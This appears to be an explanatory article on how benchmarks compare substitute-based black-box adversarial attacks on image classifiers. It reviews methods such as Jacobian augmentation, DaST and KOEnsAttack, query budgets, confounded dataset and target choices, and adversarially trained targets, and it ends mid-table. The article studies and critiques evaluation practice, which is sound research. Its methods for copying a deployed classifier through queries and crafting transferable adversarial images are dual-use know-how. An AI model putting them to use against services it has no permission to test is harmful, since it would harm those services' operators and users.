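# How benchmarks compare substitute-based black-box attacks on image classifiers

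## What a substitute-based attack is and what a benchmark of it measures

A substitute-based attack is a way of fooling an image classifier that the attacker can use but cannot look inside. The attacker sends pictures to this classifier, the target model, and collects its answers. The attacker uses those answers to train a second model, the substitute model, and then searches for small changes to a picture that make the substitute misclassify it. Many of the altered pictures also fool the target. Researchers have proposed many such attacks since 2016. Their papers rank the attacks by how often the target misclassifies the altered pictures, usually on several image datasets.

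An altered picture of this kind is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as an input x′ that lies within a small distance ε of an ordinary input x but receives a different predicted class. In symbols, d(x′, x) < ε and ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x), where d measures the distance between two images and ŷ is the model's prediction. The bound ε keeps the change small enough for a person to overlook. In the best-known case, the image network GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph as a panda, then labels it as a gibbon with high confidence after someone adds a faint pattern of noise.

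How hard it is to find such an x′ depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model and can compute its gradient, which shows whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the model's error. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs. Under probability-based access, the target returns a probability for every class, say 0.55 for cat and 0.41 for dog. Under label-based access, it returns only the label "cat". The two names come from *Delving into Data* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021). Labels give the attacker much less information, because a change to the picture that is far too small to flip the label can still shift the probabilities.

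Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. An untargeted attack can therefore succeed through a mistake that is easy to cause and does little harm. Wiyatno and colleagues give the example of confusing Siberian huskies with Alaskan malamutes, which are separate classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

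Substitute-based attacks depend on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) give a geometric account of transfer in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its predicted class changes, and they found that the boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions from an input. They also found that the adversarial inputs fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of it. But they also constructed cases without transfer, so transfer between a given pair of models has to be measured rather than assumed.

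### The attack in three steps

1. The attacker sends inputs x to the target T and stores each one with the answer T(x).
2. The attacker trains the substitute S on these pairs until S(x) resembles T(x).
3. The attacker runs a white-box attack on S, whose gradients are all available, and sends the resulting pictures to T.

In practice the first two steps alternate, because a partly trained substitute helps the attacker decide which inputs to send next. The attacker makes queries only during these two steps and needs none to craft the adversarial examples afterwards.

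Benchmarks often use four white-box attacks in the third step. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the model's error: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where L is the model's loss on image x with true class y. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats this in smaller steps, clipping the image after each one so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. PGD, projected gradient descent, is nearly the same but usually starts from a random point within the allowed region. C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong class. The targeted versions push the model towards the chosen class instead of away from the true one.

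The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* advises attackers to choose methods whose examples transfer well, such as FGSM and PGD, and a substitute with a structure similar to the target's. The first experiments are relevant to the advice about structure.

### The original attack and its seed images

This form of the attack goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* by Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), which appeared at a conference in 2017. Their attacker sees only labels and has no large training set, so the difficulty is choosing which images to send to the target. Sending every possible image would copy the target perfectly but is infeasible. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but substitutes could not learn from it.

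What worked was to begin with a handful of real images and grow the set, a procedure they named Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of the substitute's outputs with respect to the input pixels. For each image x in the set, the attacker looks up the derivatives for the class that the target assigned to x, keeps only their signs, and takes a small step λ that way:

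x_new = x + λ · sign(J_S(x)[T(x)])

Here J_S is the substitute's Jacobian, and the square brackets select the part of it for the target's label. The new image lies in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, where another label from the target is most useful. The attacker gets that label, retrains the substitute on the larger set and repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds.

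The main test ran on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on its users' data. The authors uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale handwritten digits. After 36 hours the service returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, whose design they could not inspect. They started the attack with a seed set of 150 other MNIST images. After six rounds the substitute was only 81.20% accurate on digits, but the MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on the substitute, at ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With a second seed set, 100 digits that the authors drew on a laptop trackpad, the misclassification rate was 78.72%.

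Later surveys, including *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), repeat the 84.24% figure. It is correct, but it comes from a classifier that MetaMind trained on a public dataset at the researchers' request, not from a product in use. The results on Amazon's and Google's services (96.19% and 88.94% after 800 queries) also come from MNIST classifiers trained for the study. Papernot and colleagues use "success rate" for the share of examples that fool the substitute and "transferability" for the share that fool the target, but later papers call the second share the attack success rate, or ASR.

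The two shares can differ widely, as they did on their second dataset, GTSRB, a collection of German road signs in 43 classes. At ε = 0.3, more than 98.98% of the examples fooled the substitutes, and between 64.24% and 69.03% fooled the target. The substitute with the lowest accuracy (60.12%, against 71.42% for the other two) produced examples that transferred at least as well as the others, so matching the target's accuracy is apparently not what the attacker needs most.

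The authors also tried nine substitute designs against one MNIST target. At ε = 0.4, the share of examples that fooled the target ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, which is wide for what the authors judged to be a limited effect. The best design exactly copied the target's architecture, which a real attacker would not know.

In one of their experiments, attacking through a substitute worked better than attacking the target directly. They trained an MNIST model on adversarial examples, a common defence, using ε = 0.15, and then attacked it at ε = 0.3. FGSM examples computed on the model itself fooled it 10.12% of the time, compared with 38.54% for those computed on a substitute. They argue that the defence had flattened the target's gradients near its training images without making the model robust, while the substitute's gradients had not been flattened. When they trained the target at ε = 0.3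 instead, the substitute's examples fooled it only 1.31% of the time.

### Replacing the seed images with a generator

The seed-based procedure does much worse on images more complex than digits. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, reran it from 100 seed images. The substitute reached 62.65% accuracy on FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and 25.11% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Substitutes trained on noise scored 10.00% on CIFAR-10, the same as random guessing. An attacker may also have no suitable images, for instance when the target classifies private medical images.

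Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, dropped the real images. (The name stands for data-free substitute training.) Their attacker trains two networks together. A generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into a synthetic picture x = G(z), and the attacker sends x to the target for an answer. The substitute S then learns to reduce the distance between its own output and the target's, while the generator learns to increase that distance. In the notation of a later method, by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *DST*, the two losses are

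L_S = d(T(x), S(x)) and L_G = −d(T(x), S(x)),

and each network minimises its own. With probability-based access, d compares the two lists of probabilities. With label-based access it is the cross-entropy, which is large when the substitute gives a low probability to the target's label. DaST itself uses e^(−d) as the generator's loss. This also falls as d grows, and Zhou and colleagues chose it to keep the training steady.

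This removes the need for real images because the target labels any input of the right size, even one that doesn't look like anything. The remaining problem is to find inputs worth labelling. The second loss does this by favouring inputs on which S and T disagree, since S can still learn from those. If the two agreed on every possible input, a white-box attack on S would work as well as one on T. DaST acknowledges that no finite amount of training achieves this agreement.

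When trained on this objective alone, the generator can end up producing a narrow range of images that the target assigns to only a few classes. DaST therefore gives the generator a separate branch for each class n and adds a label-control loss, which penalises images from branch n that are not classified as n. The loss uses the substitute's classifications as a stand-in for the target's, because training the generator on the target's output would require the target's gradients. This relies on the expectation that the substitute and the target become more alike as training goes on.

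The same obstacle affects the main objective. To raise the disagreement, the generator's training should take account of how T(x) changes as x changes, which an attacker cannot observe directly in a closed model. Kariyappa and colleagues estimate this by nudging each synthetic picture slightly in ten random directions, querying the target again each time, and calculating the slope from the changes in its output. The estimate was decent, since using the target's true gradients, with a reduced number of queries, raised accuracy by only 3.8% on average. However, it requires many extra queries. Later methods mostly avoid these by taking gradients from the substitute, or by training several substitutes and looking for pictures on which they disagree.

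Other successors change the pictures or the substitute. *Delving into Data* adds several losses that spread the synthetic pictures across and within classes, and trains the substitute on adversarial examples of those pictures as well, because these lie near the decision boundary. DST lets the substitute skip some of its own layers, so that its structure adapts to the target. It also drops DaST's assumption that the attacker knows how many classes the target has. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) replaces the attacker's own generator with a diffusion model, a ready-made image generator that the attacker uses through an API. Diffusion models are trained on real images, so "data-free" there means only that the attacker has no real images.

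In every version that trains a generator alongside the substitute, each update to the generator changes the kind of picture it produces, so the substitute can forget what it learned from earlier pictures. Kariyappa and colleagues store old queries and train on them again, which requires no further queries to the target and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average. But the problem remains. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) followed the leading method of this type on CIFAR-10 and found that the substitute was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% accurate after 8.8 million. An attacker without real images cannot tell which of the two models to keep. Nguyen and colleagues train the generator to preserve whatever its pictures have in common from one round to the next, and they report steadier accuracy, up to 10.3% higher than before.

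These swings concern accuracy, and their effect on attack success is less clear. DaST's probability-based substitute on CIFAR-10 classified only 25.15% of test images correctly, yet BIM examples made on it still fooled the target 59.71% of the time. The choice between measuring accuracy and measuring attack success reflects the attacker's purpose. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants a working copy of the model, from reconnaissance, where the copy is a means to a further attack. MAZE and their own method belong mainly to the literature on theft, although papers on attacks often compare against such methods.

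### Substitutes and pre-trained surrogates

A second body of work also covers black-box attacks and transfer, but its attacker never trains a model on the target's outputs. The attacker crafts adversarial examples on a pre-trained surrogate and hopes they also fool the target. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) distinguishes a "black-box" attacker, who queries the target while training a substitute, from a "blind" attacker, who cannot query it at all.

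Research on surrogate methods and research on substitute training improve different parts of the attack. Surrogate methods keep the surrogate fixed and improve the perturbation. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) sorts them by whether they optimise the perturbation directly on one or more surrogates or train a generative model to produce it. In substitute training, researchers use FGSM or PGD unchanged and improve the model the attack is run on. "Better transfer" can therefore mean a more effective perturbation in one paper and a closer copy of the target in another, so a success rate from the first kind of paper can't serve as a baseline for the second without further work.

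DaST's experiments put the two side by side, because Zhou and colleagues used a pre-trained surrogate as their baseline. It was a strong one, trained on the same images as the target. These are the untargeted results with BIM:

| Dataset | Pre-trained surrogate | DaST, probability-based | DaST, label-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.18% | 59.71% | 28.42% |

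The substitute clearly beat the surrogate on digits and matched it on photographs when it learned from probabilities, but it did worse on both when it learned from labels alone. Under PGD, the surrogate beat even the probability-based substitute on CIFAR-10, by 35.40% to 29.10%.

Training on the target's outputs seems to help most with targeted attacks, which are harder for surrogates. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between network architectures at all. Zhou and colleagues deployed an MNIST model from a tutorial on Microsoft's Azure service, and targeted BIM succeeded against it 19.31% of the time from a surrogate and 71.15% from a label-based substitute. The model was simple and had 91.93% accuracy, so the gap may be a different size for better targets.

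### The parts of a benchmark

Comparing two of these attacks requires keeping everything else the same. DST's set-up is typical. It uses four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photograph in a hundred classes) and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Each dataset has one or more target models, which are standard networks such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The attacker gets probability-based or label-based access. The baselines are five earlier data-free attacks, including DaST, MAZE and the method of *Delving into Data*. The metric is the attack success rate, averaged over ten runs, for untargeted and targeted attacks. A benchmark also needs a query budget, the number of inputs that the attacker may send to the target. MAZE allows 30 million by default, whereas the seed-based attack it beats needs only a few thousand.

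In such a benchmark, "data-free" describes only the training. For the evaluation, the researchers perturb real images from the dataset's test set.

Besides the target and the training method, results depend on the substitute's architecture and the white-box attack run on it. DST fixes both in its main comparison, using ResNet-34 and PGD. DaST shows why this is necessary with three substitutes trained against the same VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10. Under untargeted BIM, the VGG-13 substitute had the highest attack success rate, at 93.13%, compared with 59.71% for ResNet-50 and 31.70% for ResNet-18. Under untargeted FGSM, it had the lowest, at 6.87%, compared with 39.63% for ResNet-50 and 17.97% for ResNet-18.

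## Choosing the datasets and the target models

The benchmark's dataset determines the target's input image size, the number of classes it can return and how easily one class is mistaken for another, even when the attack is data-free. Most papers choose from the same six datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Colour channels | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | 1 | 10 |
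| Fashion-MNIST | clothing | 28 × 28 | 1 | 10 |
| SVHN | house numbers in street photographs | 32 × 32 | 3 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 3 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, household objects and more | 32 × 32 | 3 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | a subset of ImageNet's classes, in small format | 64 × 64 | 3 | 200 |

Researchers usually order the datasets from easy to hard for an ordinary classifier, and each step changes something different. They use MNIST mainly to check that an attack works at all. Fashion-MNIST keeps MNIST's format but replaces the digits with clothes, some of which look alike, such as shirts and pullovers, so only the content gets harder. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) goes back to digits but shows them in colour, with uneven lighting and pieces of neighbouring digits in the frame. CIFAR-10 has SVHN's format and number of classes, but its objects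 vary much more in shape and background.

CIFAR-100 tests how well an attack handles more classes. It has as many training images as CIFAR-10 (50,000), so each class gets 500 instead of 5,000. Tiny ImageNet also has 500 training images per class, but it has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, and its images are twice as wide and twice as high. A generator has to produce 784 pixel values per image for an MNIST target, 3,072 for a CIFAR target and 12,288 for a Tiny ImageNet target.

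Adding classes can make an attack harder in some ways and easier in others. With 100 classes instead of ten, the substitute has more boundaries to copy, and a targeted attack must reach one particular class out of 99 wrong ones instead of nine. But an untargeted attack can succeed by reaching any of those 99, and each label the target model returns can carry more information, at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits instead of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3.

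Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2022), ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 250,000 queries each. With untargeted PGD and probability-based access, all five baselines scored 5 to 6 percentage points higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The paper's own attack scored lower on CIFAR-100, at 94.14%, but it could hardly have risen from its 99.02% on CIFAR-10.

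Their attack's scores on the other datasets don't follow the usual order either, which ranks datasets by how hard they are to classify and not by how hard they are to attack. It reached 80.76% on MNIST, 98.93% on Fashion-MNIST and 75.59% on SVHN, so MNIST was harder for it than either CIFAR dataset. The set-up probably explains part of this. On MNIST the attacker had only 20,000 queries, the target was a small convolutional network instead of the ResNet-34 used for CIFAR-10, and the perturbation bound was different.

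### The datasets and targets of four papers

Four papers on data-free attacks show how researchers combine datasets and target models. Two are by Wang and colleagues, *Delving into Data* (2021) and *DST* (2022), and the third is by Zhang and colleagues. The most recent is *KOEnsAttack*, by Yang, Yin and colleagues, from the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision. Its attack trains two substitutes on the target's labels. It first pushes each synthetic image towards a region where the substitutes disagree, then trains them to match the target's label while giving unrelated scores to the remaining classes. The researchers hope that an example that fools both substitutes will also fool the target.

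| | *Delving into Data* | *DST* | Zhang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 | small CNN | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | – | small CNN | – |
| SVHN | – | – | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19, ResNet-34, ViT |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19, ResNet-50 | VGG-19, ResNet-50 | not named in the main paper | VGG-19, ResNet-34, ViT |
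| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | not named in the main paper | ResNet-50 |
| Default substitute | changes with the dataset | ResNet-34 | small CNN, then ResNet-18 | VGG-13 with Inception-v3 |

All of these targets are convolutional networks (CNNs) except the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. AlexNet is the oldest and simplest of the named networks. The number in a name such as VGG-16 or ResNet-50 is the network's layer count.

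Scores on the same dataset can therefore come from quite different tests. A CIFAR-10 score may come from an attack on AlexNet in one paper and on a vision transformer in another. *Delving into Data* also uses a different substitute for each dataset: a network with three convolutional layers for MNIST, VGG-13 for CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-34 for Tiny ImageNet. A year later, DST avoided this variation by using ResNet-34 throughout.

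### Why a falling score doesn't measure the dataset

DST's untargeted, probability-based results contain a series that looks like a clean measurement of dataset difficulty:

| Dataset | Classes | Target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | AlexNet | 70.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | AlexNet | 47.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | VGG-19 | 34.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | ResNet-50 | 32.28% |

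The rate falls at every step, but only the first step keeps the target's architecture. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the number of classes rises tenfold and the target changes from AlexNet to VGG-19. Between CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the image size, the number of classes and the target all change. Because the dataset and the target are confounded, we can't tell from the scores how much of the fall is due to each, or conclude that the attack copes less well with complex images.

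DST's full results include other targets that let us check some of these steps. ResNet-50 is a target on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the attack succeeded 31.39% of the time on the first and 32.28% on the second. With the architecture held fixed, the last fall in the series becomes a slight rise. DST reports averages over ten runs without their spread, so the 0.89-point difference may be noise, but it isn't evidence that Tiny ImageNet is harder. *Delving into Data* also attacks ResNet-50 on both datasets and reports a fall from 39.29% to 34.28%, but its substitute changed as well.

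The first step survives the check, but its size depends heavily on the target:

| Target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 70.48% | 47.20% | −23.28 |
| VGG-16 | 72.49% | 58.21% | −14.28 |
| ResNet-18 | 63.72% | 54.93% | −8.79 |

Moving to CIFAR-10 lowered the score for all three targets, by an average of 15.45 points. The drop for AlexNet was one and a half times the average and the drop for ResNet-18 was slightly more than half of it, so testing only one of these two models would give a misleading estimate of the average drop.

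DST doesn't use any of the same target models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so its results can't be used to isolate the effect of changing the dataset. The score for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 is 13 points lower than the score for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower than the CIFAR-10 score for VGG-16, which is from the same family as VGG-19.

The two papers by Wang and colleagues suggest that architectures have no fixed order of difficulty that could be used to correct the scores for this. On MNIST, the attack in *Delving into Data* did best against ResNet-18, then AlexNet, then VGG-16. DST, from the later paper, had the reverse order. On CIFAR-10, the earlier attack did best against AlexNet, then ResNet-18, then VGG-16, and DST again had the reverse order. How hard a target is to attack seems to depend on the attack and the substitute used.

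### What happens when datasets and targets are crossed

In a crossed design, researchers train every target architecture on every dataset. The score for architecture t on dataset d can then be split into parts:

Y(d, t) = μ + a_d + b_t + c_dt + error

Here μ is the average score, a_d is the effect of the dataset, b_t is the effect of the architecture, and c_dt is their interaction, or how much the dataset's effect varies with the architecture. If a benchmark uses a different architecture for each dataset, its results contain only the sum of these effects, and no calculation can separate them.

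DST comes close to a crossed design, in which every target model is tested on every dataset, but its datasets fall into two groups with no target model in common. MNIST and CIFAR-10 share AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, while CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet share ResNet-50. Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 as well would have linked the two groups.

KOEnsAttack supplies the missing comparison between the CIFAR datasets, because Yang and colleagues attacked the same three architectures on both. These are their PGD results with label-based access:

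| Target | Untargeted, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted, CIFAR-100 | Targeted, CIFAR-10 | Targeted, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.89% | 96.73% | 95.44% | 42.87% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.78% | 97.85% | 97.82% | 60.48% |
| ViT | 82.60% | 85.43% | 51.79% | 32.35% |

For untargeted attacks, the architecture mattered much more than the dataset. Switching from ResNet-34 to the ViT lowered the score by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. Switching from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 changed the score by about three points at most, and against the ViT it went up. Six of the seven attacks in the paper did better against the ViT on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which fits the idea that extra classes give an untargeted attack more ways to succeed.

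Targeted results, by contrast, fell by 19 to 53 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, so the extra classes made targeted attacks much harder. A claim that "CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10" should therefore specify whether the attack is targeted.

Even this grid isn't perfectly controlled. For the ResNet-34 targets, Yang and colleagues allowed their attack 3 million queries on CIFAR-10 but 4 million on CIFAR-100. The ViT may also have resisted the attack less because it is a transformer than because both substitutes, VGG-13 and Inception-v3, are convolutional. Adding a transformer substitute would test that.

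The choice of target can change the ranking of attacks as well as their scores. The baselines in KOEnsAttack include DFMS, which uses some real images as stand-ins for the training data, and DisGUIDE, which trains two substitutes and a generator that produces images they disagree on. In the untargeted comparison on CIFAR-10, DFMS beat DisGUIDE by 99.38% to 95.50% against VGG-19, but DisGUIDE led by 99.60% to 78.12% against ResNet-34. A paper that tested only one of these targets would have missed this reversal.

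A fuller design could use MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a ViT trained on each. Training each combination three times from different random starting weights gives 36 targets. The repeats are necessary because two networks with the same architecture and training data still end up with different decision boundaries. The researchers would run every attack with the same substitute, white-box method, perturbation bound and set of query budgets. They would test several budgets because one that is generous for MNIST's 784 pixel values might be too small for Tiny ImageNet's 12,288.

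This would separate the dataset from the architecture, but a dataset is itself a bundle of properties. Altered versions of the same images could separate some of them:

- CIFAR-10 in greyscale, to test colour.
- CIFAR-100 with its 20 official superclasses as labels, to test the number of classes on identical images.
- CIFAR-10 cut to 500 training images per class, to test how much data the target had.
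- Tiny ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32, to test image size.

The researchers should also report each target's accuracy on ordinary images. The same architecture can be nearly perfect on MNIST and mediocre on Tiny ImageNet, and an image that the target barely classifies correctly is probably easier to push across a decision boundary.

The main drawback is the amount of compute required. Comparing five attacks on the 36 basic targets takes 180 substitute trainings, not counting repeat runs of the attacks. A group without enough compute could still drop some datasets and keep two or three shared architectures on the rest. This would reveal more about the role of the dataset than using more datasets with a different target architecture for each.

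### The Azure example model

Several papers add a target outside the grid, an online model on Microsoft's Azure platform, and treat it as a test under real-world conditions. With untargeted PGD, DST reached an attack success rate of 95.02% using the target's output probabilities and 96.44% using only its labels. *Delving into Data* reported 96.73% and 98.91% in the same two settings. Zhang and colleagues reached 100% with BIM after 9,200 queries.

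Zhou and colleagues deployed and attacked this tutorial classifier in the DaST paper. They did not know its architecture or training method and called it "too simple". Zhang and colleagues followed the same tutorial and got a target with nearly the same accuracy, 91.80% compared with 91.93%.

The earlier papers probably attacked a logistic regression model, though none of them confirms it. The reported accuracy is close to the roughly 92% that logistic regression typically gets on MNIST, and a later Chinese-language edition of the tutorial, Microsoft Azure's *教程:使用示例 Jupyter Notebook 训练和部署图像分类模型*, trains a logistic regression on the 28 × 28 images.

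If so, the target was not a deep network at all. A logistic regression gives each class k a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, s_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k, and predicts the class with the highest score. For ten digits and 784 pixels this takes 7,850 numbers. To turn an image of class i into class j, the attacker shifts each pixel by ε in the direction sign(w_j − w_i). That raises j's score relative to i's by

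ε · Σ_p |w_jp − w_ip|,

where the sum runs over all pixels p. A small change to every pixel adds up to a large change in the scores. The best direction is also the same for every image, so a substitute that gets most of the signs right has learned nearly all that the attack needs.

The published scores fit this account. DST's untargeted success rate was 95.02% on the Azure model but 70.48% on an AlexNet trained on the same digits, so the supposedly realistic target was much easier to fool than the laboratory one. In DaST, untargeted FGSM fooled the Azure model 77.96% of the time even with a pre-trained surrogate that was trained without using that model.

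The Azure model also reverses a result from the other targets. DaST usually did much better with probabilities than with labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on Azure it did better with labels under all three white-box attacks that Zhou and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the probability-based substitute overfitting on such a simple target. Results on Azure are therefore a poor guide to results on other targets.

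A score near 95% on the Azure model is therefore very little evidence of how the attack would perform against commercial services. It does show that the attack works through a web interface, against a model whose inner workings the researchers hadn't chosen. But the researchers owned the service, so no operator was watching for suspicious traffic. DST notes that many online platforms count the queries from each address as a defence. Commercial classifiers also tend to handle larger photographs and many more categories. A more informative test would use a service that someone else trained and operates, with that operator's permission, and would report the service's query limits and its accuracy on the test images.

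### Why ordinary targets stop separating the attacks

Deep networks can also be sensitive to tiny changes, though the Azure model is an extreme case. Ordinary training rewards a network for classifying its training images correctly but doesn't penalise it for reacting strongly to such changes. Within a small distance of an image, a deep network often behaves roughly like a linear model, so thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up in the same way. If ε is larger than the distance to the nearest boundary for most images, a rough direction from a mediocre substitute is enough, and both good and mediocre attacks approach 100% success.

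Untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10 are now too close to 100% to be a useful way to compare these attacks. Against ResNet-34, KOEnsAttack scored 99.78%, DisGUIDE 99.60% and STDatav2, which uses some real images, 99.14%. On the full test set of 10,000 images, the gap between the first two would be 18 images. Yang and colleagues' attack has a real advantage that the success rates don't reflect, because it used 3 million queries and the others used 8 million.

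Targeted attacks succeed less often, which leaves more room for differences between methods. On Tiny ImageNet, KOEnsAttack's targeted success rate was 15.22%, and no baseline exceeded 2.61%. Its untargeted rate there was 78.23%, against 57.58% for the best baseline. Using a harder dataset or targeted attacks can therefore restore the differences between methods, but neither shows how they perform against a defended target.

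### Adversarially trained targets

The standard protection is adversarial training. At each training step, the defender computes adversarial examples for the current network and trains it to classify them correctly:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximisation finds the allowed change δ to each image x that most increases the loss L, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed images. This moves the decision boundaries away from the training images, but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat.

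In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) measured how much the target's training method matters for black-box attacks. They ran 13 untargeted attacks on two ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The training method was the only deliberate difference between the targets. The attacks used 5,000 validation images and could change each pixel by at most 4/255.

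None of the 13 attacks in RobustBlack trains a substitute on the target's outputs. Nine craft adversarial examples on a pre-trained surrogate and transfer them to the target. Two, Square and SignFlip, only query the target, and two more, BASES and TREMBA, combine queries with surrogates. RobustBlack is therefore indirect evidence about attacks that train a substitute, though those attacks also transfer examples from one model to another.

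Eleven of the 13 attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against the ordinary ResNet-50, but none reached 17% against the adversarially trained one. The table gives the results for three of the strongest attacks. It also includes Swin-L, which Djilani and colleagues tested in a second experiment. Swin-L is a large transformer at the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers.

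| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L from RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV (surrogate) | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| TREMBA (surrogate and queries) | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES (surrogates and queries) | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |

Elsewhere the paper gives LGV's drop as 87.39% to 2.17%, which doesn't affect the conclusion. Square, which uses no surrogate, was the best attack on the defended ResNet-50, at 16.05%. More effort helped the transfer attacks only a little. In a separate test against the defended model, five times as many iterations raised LGV from 15.16% to 16.39%.

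The second experiment covered nine defended models from RobustBench, which ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks. Models that resisted AutoAttack better generally resisted black-box attacks better too. The one notable exception was the second-ranked model, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Several black-box attacks succeeded more often against it than against models far below it on the leaderboard. Djilani and colleagues suggest this is because the ordinary network resembles the surrogates that attackers normally use. Model size was a poor guide to how hard a model was to attack, since among the largest models, going from the base to the large version of an architecture hardly changed the black-box success rates.

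A third experiment is the most directly relevant to benchmarks, because it shows that the best attack set-up for an ordinary target can be the wrong one for a defended target. When Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones, the success rate fell by 35.19 points on average against the ordinary ResNet-50 but rose by about 6.5 points against defended targets. GHOST's success rate, for instance, fell from 49.36% to 17.95% on the ordinary ResNet-50 but rose from 0.53% to 8.16% on the defended Swin-L.

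A substitute learns from the target's outputs, so it might adapt to a defended target by itself, whereas a pre-trained surrogate has to be chosen in advance. Almost no examples transferred to the more strongly defended of Papernot and colleagues' MNIST targets, but newer methods than their seed-based attack might do better. The four grids of datasets and targets above can't show whether they do, because none includes an adversarially trained target. Adding an adversarially trained version of one existing target, with the same architecture and dataset, would take fairly little work and would show whether the ranking of the attacks stays the same.

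## Stating what the attacker knows and choosing baselines to match

An attack can also have a higher success rate than others because its attacker knew more at the start, which the success rate doesn't show. A results table can compare an attacker who had the target's own training images with one who had only random noise, and readers can mistake the first attacker's advantage for a better method.

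Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by their assumptions about the attacker. (The title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.) They use four axes:

- Interactive queries: the attacker either can or can't query the target before sending the final adversarial example.
- Detail of the answer: the target returns only a label, confidence scores for its k most likely classes (top-k), or scores for all classes. The first and last of these are label-based and probability-based access.
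- Quality of the attacker's data: the images and labels that the attacker holds at the start come from the same distribution as the target's training data, overlap with it partly, or don't overlap with it at all.
- Quantity of the attacker's data: there is either enough to train a useful model or not. Suya and colleagues leave "useful" open, but suggest a threshold such as accuracy within a chosen margin of the target's.

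How much detail the target returns matters only if the attacker can query it, so the axes give 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues list no published attack for 12 of them, including all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. They call this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since anyone can download many roughly similar images but hardly anyone can sample from a company's private dataset.

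A ready-made model brings in data indirectly. If a company trains a classifier on private photographs and then publishes it, an attacker who uses that classifier benefits from the photographs without ever seeing them. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such an attack by the quality of the data behind the model. Here is where some familiar attacks fall, along with one that uses an image generator:

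| Attack | Target's answer | Overlap with the target's data | Attacker's own images | Ready-made model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
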